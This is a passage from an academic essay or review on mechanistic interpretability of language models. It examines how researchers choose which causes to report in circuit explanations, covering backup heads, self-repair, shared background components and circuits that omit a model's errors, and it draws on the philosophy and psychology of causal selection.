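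Researchers have an advantage over a witness to the broken bottle because they can record what every component did. In IOI, the backup name movers are in Billy's position. To apply the definition, a researcher would ablate the name movers while holding the backups at their clean values, then check whether the model still gives the right answer. Path patching works in roughly this way, because it keeps the other heads at their clean values.

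Running a circuit alone sets everything outside it to zero or to an average, while the definition only allows a researcher to hold other variables at the values they actually had. For example, the three-edge IOI circuit gives the right answer when most of head 10.7's inputs are zero, which never happens on an ordinary run. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backup heads because all the circuits are already active in the intact model, which would make IOI a case of overdetermination. But a component can be active without contributing to the right answer, as head 10.7 is, so a circuit's accuracy when run alone isn't enough to establish overdetermination.

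### How much of self-repair is backup

The backup heads were an early example of self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that whole layers do this too. When researchers ablated one attention layer, another increased its effect. Self-repair is a strange thing for a model to learn, since nobody ablates its layers in ordinary use.

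*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) treats backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption, and warns that ordinary overdetermination is also very common in networks. Ablating components one at a time misses every cause that has a substitute. Methods that rely on this therefore probably miss more components than researchers expect, and it isn't clear how many.

Some self-repair happens without any other component taking over the removed head's function. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary training text across several families of models. Self-repair was usually incomplete, but it varied a great deal between prompts and sometimes overshot the original effect. Part of it came from the final rescaling of the residual stream. Removing a head can shrink the stream, and the rescaling then makes all the remaining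 contributions larger.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further and argues that apparent repair is often opposition that was already there. Suppose one head raises the right name's logit by 3 and another responds to it by lowering the logit by 1. Ablating the first head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3, as if something had compensated for the ablation. The paper identifies seven heads in IOI that follow this pattern, and all of them act as counterweights in the clean model. Unlike Billy, a counterweight was already active before the ablation and was lowering the logit, so recording what each head does beforehand is enough to tell the two apart.

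### Limits of the definition

Checking the definition exactly is impractical for a large network. Even in GPT-2 small, there are 2¹⁵⁵ possible choices of which other heads and MLP blocks to hold fixed when testing a single head. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, can find every minimal cause with up to 28 variables, but the variables are features of the input, such as a loan applicant's income, rather than internal components. They found more than one minimal cause in 68.7 per cent of cases, and they argue for reporting all of them, since an auditor who sees only one could miss an independent reason for the decision.

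The definition also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas backup heads contribute a little even on ordinary runs. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe an earlier proposal by Hana Chockler and Halpern to measure a cause's degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

A variable's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that must be changed before the outcome depends on it. If two pathways are each sufficient, each has a responsibility of 1/2, and with ten pathways each has 1/10. Instead of searching for a single suitable set of variables to hold fixed, Urbaniak and colleagues average over many randomly chosen sets. This makes the method feasible for larger models, but the average can miss a dependence that appears for only a few sets.

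*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses a related score that counts the variables held fixed. It gives Suzy's throw 1/2 and excludes Billy's. By the same formula, two rocks that hit together would also get 1/2 each, so the score separates a cause from a backup, but we can't tell from it whether the cause acted alone.

### One circuit, a shared core or the whole family

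Suppose a behaviour needs component A and also needs either B or C. Three runs of a search return {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B}. A researcher could report the result in at least four ways:

| Report | Contents | Works alone | Mistake a reader might make |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first circuit | A, B | Yes | Expecting the behaviour to fail without B |
| The strict core | A | No | Thinking that A is enough |
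| The majority core | A, B | Yes | Expecting the behaviour to fail without B |
| The whole family | A, and either B or C | Yes | Thinking that B and C both acted |

A single circuit is acceptable if the report presents it as one sufficient set among possibly many, which is how Chen and colleagues think researchers should read existing circuits. But a single circuit is a poor guide to ablation, because readers can't tell which parts have substitutes.

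The strict core avoids naming arbitrary alternatives but can fail, as it did in the larger Pythia models. It also shrinks as researchers run more searches, and if a behaviour has two separate pathways, it is empty. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. This removes noise well, and it recovered nearly all the performance on the copying task. But how often a search selects B over C may reflect the order in which the algorithm tests edges rather than anything about the model.

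Listing the whole family gives the most information, but the list quickly becomes too long to read. The 20 IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found together contain 7,382 edges, over a fifth of the model's edges, and one toy network has 910,000 interpretations. A formula such as "A, and either B or C" is much shorter. For IOI, part of it might be "the S-inhibition heads, and either the name movers or their backups", which correctly predicts that ablating the name movers does little harm. The explanation could add that the name movers write the answer on ordinary runs, so that the reader knows which alternative was responsible.

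### What each answer recommends

The five answers to the selection problem handle substitutes differently. In the table, A and B are each sufficient for a behaviour. In the middle column both act, and in the last column B acts only if A fails.

| Answer | Both at work | B is only a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest faithful set | Either one | Either one |
| Departure from the normal | The more common one, on the Icard measure | A, if it follows people's judgements about Suzy and Billy |
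| Difference from an alternative | Both, if both differ | A |
| Usefulness for a purpose | Both for disabling the behaviour, either for restoring it | Both for disabling it, A for explaining one answer |
| Stability at low cost | Either one | A |

When both components are at work, the contrast answer requires denoising, because noising them one at a time would find neither.

Stability gives a clear result for backups. Suppose A produces a behaviour and B is its backup. Small alterations leave A intact 90 per cent of the time, and B can independently step in 90 per cent of the time, so the behaviour survives 99 per cent of alterations. Holding A at its clean value raises this to 100 per cent. Holding B at its clean value lowers it to 90 per cent, because B stays idle and cannot step in when A fails. Under causal economy, an explanation would therefore cite A and leave out B. If both are active,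 holding either one fixed adds the same one percentage point, so there is no reason on this account to prefer one, and little instability left to explain.

The smallest-set rule can't distinguish a cause, A, from its backup, B. To test whether B is a faithful circuit, researchers ablate everything else, including A. B then takes over and reproduces the behaviour, so it passes even though it did nothing on the original run. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would reject B alone, but it would also reject A alone and require both, so researchers would still need to state separately which component produced the answer.

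## Whether components needed for every task belong in the explanation

Some components seem to be needed for every task, much as oxygen is needed for a fire. Removing them stops a model from completing IOI sentences, but also from adding numbers or answering science questions. If an explanation of IOI includes these components, it lists real causes that have little to do with IOI in particular, but if it omits them, the mechanism it describes can't run.

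### Circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani measured how common such components are in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, IOI, reading an object's colour from a passage, and the easy and hard sets of a school science test (ARC). They scored components with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which uses a modified gradient that conserves the total credit from one layer to the next. They built one set of circuits from whole heads and MLP blocks, and another from single MLP neurons:

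1. For each of 1,000 prompts, keep the 10 per cent of components with the highest scores.
2. Put a component in the task's circuit if it appears for at least half of the prompts.
3. Measure reuse, the average share of a prompt's own components that belong to the task's circuit.
4. Zero-ablate the task's circuit and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts. Compare this with removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and blocks.
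5. Remove the other five tasks' circuits, one at a time, and measure accuracy on the same task.

The last step gives a measure of task specificity:

specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing another task's circuit

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse (per cent) | 88.6 | 78.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
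| Damage beyond a random set (per cent of normal accuracy) | 56 | 11 | 49 | 50 |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components recur reliably from prompt to prompt, but removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task hardly more than removing another task's circuit. Neuron-level circuits are much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur across prompts. Li and Subramani tried learned features in only one model, Gemma 2 2B, where the features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

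Some of the overlap between tasks follows from the size of the units. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a 10 per cent circuit has about 24 components, and under EAP-IG at least 20 of them were MLP blocks on average. Any two sets of 20 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 14. The overlap therefore shows that blocks rank above heads on every task, but not that the tasks use the blocks in the same way. Smaller circuits can also be more specific to a task. When circuits contained only the top 1 per cent of components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models.

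The choice of attribution method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. At the component level, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. Circuits that the same method found for different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP. Some of the disagreement between methods may come from the direction of patching. RelP, as Li and Subramani used it, estimates the effect of putting clean values into the reference run, whereas EAP-IG averages over blends of the two prompts. Whatever the cause, a component that one method finds in every task's circuit may be missing from the other method's circuits.

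### The components that all six tasks share

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. One head puts 76 per cent of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the question. Such heads are known as attention sinks. Another puts 74 per cent of its attention on the body of the prompt, much of it on what the task depends on: the digits in addition, the names in IOI and the truth values in logic. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and in multiple-choice questions it attends to the answer labels.

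The head that finds digits in one task and names in another is less like oxygen than the attention sink is, because what it passes on differs from prompt to prompt, even though every task may need it. The same may be true of the MLP blocks, which Li and Subramani didn't analyse individually. They repeated their experiments with mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average. Ablating the component-level circuits then did slightly more damage than before, and the loss exceeded that from ablating the random set by 59 per cent of normal accuracy. If these circuits supplied only a constant signal, the average would have supplied it too, and the models would have kept working. The result shows that the output of some components varies in a way that matters, but not that this is true of every component.

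Li and Subramani also removed the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. This usually damaged other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit contained the components. The exception was addition, which lost 95 per cent of its accuracy when its components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25 per cent on average. Comparing which components belong to each circuit is therefore a poor way to find the ones specific to a task.

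### Twelve neurons that barely vary

Yavuz found a clearer counterpart of oxygen. In his first study, the small model Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capital cities for each of ten countries. He selected 12 neurons whose removal hurt performance most. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while removing 12 random neurons changed nothing. Removing the selected neurons also did similar damage on reworded questions and cut the lead by 24 per cent on ten new ones.

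Yavuz found no evidence that these neurons carried anything about a particular country, although the results above would normally suggest that they help the model to retrieve capitals. When he replaced their values with those from other capital questions, the lead stayed almost exactly the same. The values typically had a magnitude of about 2.5 and differed from their average by only about 0.12, so setting them to zero had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on. By contrast, the neurons in his second study were about as sensitive to values from another question as to zeros.

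*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same pattern in the residual stream of LLaMA2, where a few values are enormously larger than the rest. These values hardly depend on the input. The models still work when researchers fix them at their averages, but not when they set them to zero. The paper therefore compares them to biases, the fixed numbers that a network adds regardless of its input.

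Yavuz tested only capital questions, so his 12 neurons might matter for every task or only for questions with two lettered options. Whether a component varies between prompts is a separate question from whether other tasks need it:

| | Removal hurts mainly this task | Removal hurts most tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same output on every prompt of the task | A neuron that signals "answer with a letter" (hypothetical) | Massive activations |
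| Output varies between prompts | Most neuron-level circuits | Shared MLP blocks, probably |

### Constant factors in everyday judgement

People treat constant factors differently from common ones. In *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*, the psychologists Cheng and Novick (1992) argue that people judge a cause by its contrast, which is the probability of the effect with the factor minus its probability without it. This is the simpler measure that Icard and colleagues later rejected. Cheng and Novick add that people calculate the contrast over a limited set of cases, called the focal set. For a forest fire, the focal set is usually other days in the same forest. Oxygen was present on all of those days, so there are no days without it to compare, and oxygen's contrast is undefined. If a factor is constant in the focal set but makes a difference in some other set, people call it an enabling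 condition. If it makes no difference in any set, it is irrelevant.

They tested this in 1991 with stories about plants. In one version of the corn story, many plants matured in the four fields with fresh soil, but not in a fifth where earlier farming had used up the nutrients. All five fields had sun, water and a house nearby. Readers called the nutrients a cause, sun and water enabling conditions, and the house irrelevant. In a story about dandelions, sunlight varied and nutrients stayed constant, and readers called sunlight a cause and nutrients an enabling condition. The answers were the same whether the varying factor was present in most places or only a few.

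That last result seems to conflict with the experiments on normality, in which people gave rare causes higher ratings when an outcome needed both causes. The two results can both hold if people first set aside factors that never vary and then use frequency to choose among the rest. Each plant story had only one varying factor, and readers sorted factors into categories, whereas in the normality experiments people rated how strongly they agreed that something was a cause, often when both candidates could have been different. Woodward uses dry leaves instead of oxygen as his standard example because people don't judge an always-present factor to be a cause at all.

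Yavuz's neurons fit the definition of an enabling condition. They provide no contrast to measure within the set of capital questions, but zero ablation creates another set of cases in which they are missing and the model does worse. The shared MLP blocks fit the definition less well if their outputs vary, because that variation could help explain why the model gave one answer and not another. Similarly, a car needs both its engine and its steering wheel on every journey, but the position of the wheel helps explain which town it reached.

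*Causal reasoning with mental models* describes a rival account in which "A causes B" rules out A happening without B, while "A enables B" allows it. On this view, an enabling condition doesn't have to be constant. The account is hard to apply to networks because hardly any single component is sufficient for a behaviour, so nearly all would count as enabling.

### What the five answers recommend

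The five answers to the selection problem give different advice about the two kinds of component:

| Answer | Nearly constant output | Needed for every task, but varying |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest faithful set | Report under zero ablation, omit under mean ablation | Report |
| Departure from the normal | Omit | Omit, if being active is what counts as normal |
| Difference from an alternative | Omit, unless the alternative lacks it | Report if its output differs on the reference prompt |
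| Usefulness for a purpose | Report for shrinking the model, omit for monitoring | Report for editing, to warn of side effects |
| Stability at low cost | Omit | Report if small alterations disturb it and the description is short |

The smallest-set rule can give different results under different ablations. If a faithfulness test replaces the outputs of components outside the circuit with their averages, a component whose output is constant keeps working, so the rule can leave it out. A researcher who switches from mean to zero ablation could therefore find additional causes that the model was already using.

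When a behaviour needs several components, the Icard measure ranks an always-active one last. Pearl's *Sufficient Causes* similarly compares how likely oxygen and a struck match would each be to produce a fire where there was none. The match scores higher because oxygen is nearly always present when a match is struck, while a lit match is rarely present when oxygen is added. Both calculations treat a factor as present or absent, so neither is much use for a block that is always active but writes a different output each time.

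### Leaving them out or reporting them

A component that every task needs doesn't explain why the model shows this behaviour rather than another, which is the main reason to omit it. In a Gemma model, Li and Subramani's method gave logic and IOI identical circuits, so a reader couldn't tell from the circuit which task it explained. A neuron whose activation is constant also lacks specificity in Woodward's sense, since it doesn't take different states for different answers.

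Reporting shared components can also mislead readers, because overlap alone is weak evidence that two tasks use the same method. Even addition and science questions share many components. According to Li and Subramani, researchers had found that IOI and a task about coloured objects share 78 per cent of their heads in GPT-2 Medium, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. They may be right about those two tasks, but the overlap is not enough to show it.

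However, removing the components needed for every task breaks the behaviour, and they may perform much of the computation behind it. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B three facts about which points in a small graph were connected, then asked about the first or the second fact. Adding a vector to the models' early activations made them answer about the other fact, even though the written question was unchanged. This worked on all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers.

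The edit made the same heads respond to a different fact. When the written question was about the first fact, the edit raised the second fact's share of the response by 79 percentage points in one Gemma head and 97 in another. A list of heads would miss this change because it would be the same for both questions. However, restoring either head's original output alone undid less than 2 per cent of the edit's effect on the answer.

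A shared core can also be a discovery. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) looked for the heads behind models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt, searching separately for different kinds of relation between words. The searches repeatedly found a common set of heads that worked across relations. This was informative because the models could have produced the same general tendency with separate heads for each relation. Li and Subramani similarly suggest that reusable operations may help models to generalise.

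The argument for leaving out components needed for every task is convincing when their output is constant. When their output varies with the input, the argument only justifies leaving out their names, not a description of what they do. "Block 12 matters for addition" is uninformative if block 12 matters for every task, but a description of what the block does with the digits could be a central part of the explanation.

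### Listing them as background

A natural compromise is to list the components specific to the task separately from those that other tasks also need. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) makes a similar distinction between parameters that matter for every language and those that matter mainly for one. It ablates each group and measures how well the model still predicts people's brain activity. Removing the shared core had a larger effect than removing the parameters for one language, which mostly affected predictions for native speakers of that language. A report that left out the core would have omitted the parameters with the larger effect, and a single combined list would have hidden the difference between languages.

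Listing task-specific components separately from those needed for every task requires a boundary between them, but the evidence suggests that specificity comes in degrees. In the multilingual study, the components used for English and French overlapped more with each other than either set did with those used for Chinese. *Weight Patching* (2026) restored 2,000 neurons found for one instruction-following task and tested them on six such tasks. The neurons usually helped most on the task they came from, but also helped on others.

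Whether a component counts as specific to a task or as background also depends on which other tasks the researcher tries. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the neurons most selective for each of 46 tasks. Ablating the neurons found for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 per cent, but by less than 0.5 per cent on tasks in other domains, such as physical reasoning. These neurons are specific when the comparison is physical reasoning but look like background when it is another language task. A report should therefore name the comparison tasks as well as the reference prompt.

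"Background" can also cover several different roles. *Interactive causes and causal selection* uses examples from ecology to argue that philosophers wrongly group enabling factors with modifying ones, and that separating them helps to show which factors an explanation should cite. A list of a network's background components could likewise distinguish a constant offset from a head that finds the relevant words in every task. An explanation would be more useful still if it reported how much removing each component harms performance on this task and, on average, on the others. Readers could then decide for themselves which components count as background.

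### Controls that tell the two kinds apart

The usual control, removing random components of the same kind, can't identify background components. Yavuz's 12 neurons passed it easily, but replacing their values with those from other questions showed that the values were constant. This second control takes little work once the neurons have been chosen. It would not detect a shared component whose values vary, so a researcher also has to remove the component and test the model on other tasks.

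Even then, one task may lose more accuracy because it is easier to disrupt. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) therefore looks for a double dissociation, in which removing one part mainly harms the first task and removing another part mainly harms the second. If the first task were only more fragile, it would lose more accuracy in both cases.

A stricter control matches components for general importance. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes comparing a candidate with components of the same kind, in the same layer, that matter about as much in general, and crediting it only with the excess:

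specificity = effect of the candidate − effect of the matched control

His own experiments show why the match matters. He tested whether models reuse a misleading hint when they explain an answer that the hint influenced. In one model, a direction fitted to the hint had a large effect, well above that of a random direction, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of it. Whole MLP blocks may have no good match, because each layer has only one block and half of the blocks in Llama-3.2-3B are in the shared set.

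When every control suggests that components are shared, the method may be unable to detect specific ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* addressed this possibility in its two-rule models by checking, before any circuit search, whether the rules depended on different parts. In six of the seven models, removing the heads in certain layers impaired a copying rule but spared a memorised one, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The circuit search included only those six. Li and Subramani's neuron-level results provide a similar check, since the same ablation test found almost no specificity in whole components but a good deal in neurons.

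These controls would help show what the MLP blocks missing from the IOI circuit contribute. GPT-2 small fails at IOI without the MLP blocks after the first, but it would fail whether those blocks supply a constant, process names in a way that many tasks need, or do something specific to IOI. Replacing their outputs with averages over IOI sentences would test whether they supply a constant, and removing them during unrelated tasks would help distinguish the other two possibilities.

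## Whether the criteria correct the researcher's expectations or repeat them

A researcher who separates task-specific components from background ones must first choose which tasks to compare. Each of the five answers to the selection problem starts with a similar choice, so each is open to the objection that it is circular. If researchers choose the task, norm, contrast or purpose, the causes they report may only reflect that choice.

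| Answer | What the researcher supplies | What depends on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest faithful set | Task, score and threshold | Which components meet the threshold |
| Departure from the normal | A norm or a reference class | How often each component is active |
| Difference from an alternative | A reference prompt | Which components differ, and with what effect |
| Usefulness for a purpose | A goal and a set of tools | Which intervention achieves the goal |
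| Stability at low cost | A range of alterations and a measure of content | How often the behaviour survives |

The researcher's choice of settings doesn't fix the result, so the criteria don't simply repeat the researcher's expectations. Wong and colleagues, for example, got very different results from Llama and Qwen with the same kind of reference prompt. But researchers can still bias the results by trying several settings and keeping the one whose result looks right, or by using a setting that excludes some causes before the experiment starts.

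### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

The best evidence that a setting can exclude causes comes from the model's errors. GPT-2 small gets about one IOI sentence in a hundred wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits for the task get the same sentences wrong. They split the test sentences by whether the full model had answered correctly, then measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the model. With mean ablation, the results in per cent were:

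| Circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3 | 11.8 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1 | 41.7 |
| Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3 | 11.4 |

There are only two names to choose from, so when the published circuit fails to reproduce one of the model's errors, it gives the right name. This happens on about 85 per cent of the sentences that the model gets wrong.

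Leaving out the causes of a model's errors hardly changes the usual scores. The published circuit scored 0.96 on the normalised measure of faithfulness. The model got 884 of 100,000 test sentences wrong, so a "circuit" that always gave the right name would agree with it 99.1 per cent of the time without reproducing any of its errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose one component pushes the model towards the wrong name by 4 logits in 1 per cent of sentences and does nothing in the rest. Its average effect is 0.04 logits, or about 1 per cent of the model's average logit difference. Most thresholds would exclude it, even if it caused all the model's mistakes.

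The three automated methods all tried to match the model's whole output distribution, which doesn't favour the right answer as a target, so the logit difference doesn't explain why their circuits reproduce so few of the model's errors. The rarity of errors does seem to be part of the reason, with only 135 in the 13,000 sentences used to find the circuits. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, error agreement rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0.

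The rarity of errors can't be the whole explanation, though. Gemma-2 2B got 38 per cent of the examples in the discovery set for the harder ARC science questions wrong, yet a circuit with 1 per cent of the model's edges reproduced 80.3 per cent of the model's correct answers and only 54.4 per cent of its errors.

Some of the remaining gap arises because the model's errors often have small margins. When its top two answers have nearly equal logits, a small difference between the circuit and the model can change which answer ranks first. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had reached by a similar margin. For one Llama circuit on the harder ARC questions, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0 per cent overall to 46.7 per cent in the matched sample, below the 54.9 per cent for errors. Several other ARC gaps also shrank.

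Matching changed the results much less on IOI. The published circuit still reproduced 94.9 per cent of the matched correct answers and 14.8 per cent of the errors, and a gap remained in all twelve combinations of circuit and ablation. On the docstring task, an EAP-IG circuit with mean ablation reproduced more of the model's errors (69.4 per cent) than of its correct answers (65.6 per cent). With resample ablation, it reproduced 66.3 per cent of each. The evidence that circuits leave out the causes of failure is therefore strong for IOI and mixed for other tasks.

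### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the published IOI circuit was missing. They considered adding any head at particular positions in the sentence, such as the recipient's name or the last word. The search rewarded additions that reproduced errors, and penalised large additions and any substantial loss of agreement on correct answers. It selected 63 head-position nodes.

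On 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong, the extended circuit raised agreement with the model's errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent and lowered agreement with its correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. The circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so overall agreement rose by only 31 sentences, or about 0.1 per cent of the total. A researcher who looked only at overall agreement would have had little reason to add the nodes.

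A search for components that reproduce errors is likely to find some, so its result needs to be compared with controls. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17 and 41 per cent of the errors, with a median of 29, so part of the improvement would have come from adding almost anything. A simple push towards the repeated name, tuned to lose as many correct answers, reproduced 20 per cent. Both controls reproduced far fewer errors than the components the search found, which reproduced 75 per cent.

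The added heads also revealed an influence that the task definition gives no reason to expect. The correct completion of "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" is "Sara", but the model ranks "Courtney" higher. Some of the added heads carry information about the object, here the bone, and this information changes how the S-inhibition heads treat the repeated name. The name movers then attend to the wrong name.

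To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what they would have read if the word had been "snack". This restored the right answer in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the same replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object affects which name the model chooses, even though researchers define IOI so that the right answer depends only on the names. Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the object matters.

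### Contrasts chosen to fit

Zhang and colleagues could expose the omission because the task and the ablations were explicit. Franklin-Hall objects that theories on which people select causes relative to a population, a framework or a contrast leave the corresponding choice implicit.

She points out that people often select causes without mentioning any of these. When asked why a window broke, they cite the thrown brick, not the absence of a wall in front of the glass, although a wall would have saved the window. Selection is also systematic in ways that need explaining. Biologists usually treat the cell's machinery for transcribing genes as background when they explain development. If a theory says they do this because the machinery is part of their framework, it still has to explain why they put it there.

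Defenders of these accounts could reply that the contrast or framework is often unstated, and that explaining why people ask the questions they do isn't a philosopher's job. Franklin-Hall answers that these replies together make the accounts nearly immune to counterexamples. Whatever causes people select, a defender can afterwards propose an unstated contrast that would have led people to select them. She accepts that this doesn't show the accounts are false.

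Livengood and Rose, in *Experimental Philosophy and Causal Attribution*, describe an experiment that shows how such freedom can affect a test. An earlier theory by Hitchcock requires each variable to have a default value. Participants read that Lauren and Jane logged in to an unstable computer system at the same time and crashed it. They then rated what had caused the crash. The ratings support Hitchcock's theory if the default is logging in, and count against it if the default is not logging in. The experimenters argued that, under the theory, the default is not logging in, because logging in is a voluntary departure from a state of rest. But participants may have regarded logging in as a normal thing to do at work.

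Franklin-Hall's objection is weaker against activation patching, because researchers have to specify a reference prompt to run it. The objection still applies if they try several reference prompts and publish the one that gives the tidiest circuit.

### Fixing the question first

Woodward defends the view that causal selection depends on people's interests. He holds that different interests lead to different causal questions, and that once someone has specified the question, an answer can be objectively right or wrong. He is responding to *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, in which Bebb and Beebee worry that if causal claims depend on norms, causation itself may depend on us.

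One of their examples illustrates his point. An assassin gives a victim 25 milligrams of a poison when 20 would have been enough to kill. Giving 25 milligrams rather than none caused the death, but giving 25 rather than 20 did not. The comparison with no poison matters in a murder trial, and the comparison with 20 milligrams matters to an assassin annoyed at wasting 5. Both claims are true whoever makes them. In *Norms in Actual Causation*, McDonald defends a similar view, that something is a cause relative to a range of alternative possibilities. People's interests determine which of these causal relations they pick out, but not whether the relations hold.

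Once the question is fixed, the correct answer can also be one that most people wouldn't give. If the question is where to intervene, Woodward's answer for the malnourished patient is malnutrition, not the infection that a coroner would record.

Woodward's reply doesn't fully answer Franklin-Hall, because she is concerned with cases where nobody has specified the question. But it does suggest how to interpret the IOI results. The published circuit explains well how GPT-2 small gets the right name, but explains poorly what determines which name it chooses. It would be a mistake to investigate the first question and report the result as an answer to the second.

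### Norms as a bias or as a tool

Norms are harder to fix in advance than contrasts, since people seem to apply them without deciding to. *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation* (Alicke, Mandel and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1992 experiment about John, who has a car accident on his way home. In one version he is going home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and in the other, a vial of cocaine. Each version includes an obstacle, such as an oil slick or a tree branch in front of a stop sign. Whatever the obstacle, people were more likely to name John as the primary cause if he was hiding cocaine, although his motive had no bearing on how the cars collided.

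In Alicke's "culpable control" model, people first react to someone's character or behaviour, then interpret the evidence in a way that justifies blame or praise. Another experiment tried to separate the effect of blame or praise from that of breaking a norm. In its scenario, a biology class obtains its final exam in advance. One student, John Granger, either cheats or doesn't, and either all of his classmates cheat or none do. John gets the last A available, so another student misses the grade she needed for medical school.

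People rated Granger as more of a cause when he cheated than when he didn't, and their ratings were lowest by far when he was the only one who refused to cheat. If departing from the norm made someone seem more of a cause, his ratings should have been higher whenever he did the opposite of his classmates. Alicke and colleagues take the ratings as clear support for the culpable control model. But the ratings are weaker evidence against the normality account than they seem, because cheating breaks a rule even if everyone does it. In the story of the missing pens, too, the rule mattered more to people than how often anyone followed it.

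A third experiment, which Livengood and Rose describe, kept the physical cause the same in two versions of a story. In both, Mr Turnbull shoots Poole in Turnbull's home. Poole is either a doctor looking after the house or an ex-convict who has broken in. Poole's character affected how far people thought Turnbull had caused the death, but only through how much they blamed Turnbull, since it made no further difference once the researchers took the blame ratings into account.

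These results suggest bias but don't establish it, because attending to broken rules may help people find which cause to change, as Hitchcock and Knobe argue. Bebb and Beebee review several proposed psychological mechanisms and conclude that experiments can identify the mechanism without showing whether it is defective. Researchers on both sides of that question mostly rely on philosophical views about what the concept of causation is for. Bebb and Beebee quote David Rose, one of Alicke's collaborators: "Where I see a glaringly defective epistemic process, others see an epistemically appropriate process". Bebb and Beebee add a third possibility, that people regard both factors as causes and name the one most worth mentioning. The usual rating questions aren't designed to detect this.

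Experiments may still help. Güver and Kneer, in *Causation, Foreseeability, and Norms*, contrast the view that norms bias causal judgements with the view that these judgements are really about responsibility. Only the bias view predicts that details peripheral to someone's responsibility will affect how much people see that person as a cause. John's cocaine may be such a detail, although someone could argue that a bad motive makes him more responsible.

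Woodward thinks that the influence of norms on people's judgements often serves a purpose, but that those judgements don't always serve it well. Researchers can therefore assess a norm by asking whether the causes it selects help to achieve the stated aim.

People don't blame attention heads, so the culpable control model doesn't apply directly to networks. But researchers do judge outputs as right or wrong, and they usually define a task by its right answers. This norm is useful for explaining how a model can do IOI at all, but it excludes much of what someone would need to predict or repair the model's mistakes. Statistical norms need a similar check, because the choice of reference class can determine which components count as unusual.

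### Choosing the variables

Some researchers take the charge of circularity further and argue that the choice of causal variables is always subjective. Causal inference starts from variables that somebody has already defined, and its methods don't show whether those definitions are good. For example, the question of whether obesity causes death is unclear until someone specifies how a person's weight would change, since dieting and illness could affect survival differently. The claim that a certain attention head makes a model truthful is similarly unclear until someone defines truthfulness.

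Using an algorithm to find the variables in the data would still involve the researcher's judgment. The algorithm needs assumptions, such as that the variables are statistically independent, and researchers check those assumptions partly by seeing whether the results look right to them. On this argument, the best anyone can do is make the subjective step reproducible. Researchers would describe each variable in ordinary language, have a language model label text according to the description, check a sample by hand, and publish the labelling procedure with the code.

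The argument works better for concepts than for components. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small has a definite output, which anyone can overwrite, whatever they think the head is for. Calling the head a name mover is an interpretation, and it can be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this label by checking which names the head copies.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. They compare networks with living things, which biologists study as ecosystems, organisms, cells or molecules depending on their aims. But they would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so a researcher who is free to choose the variables can still find that the predictions fail.

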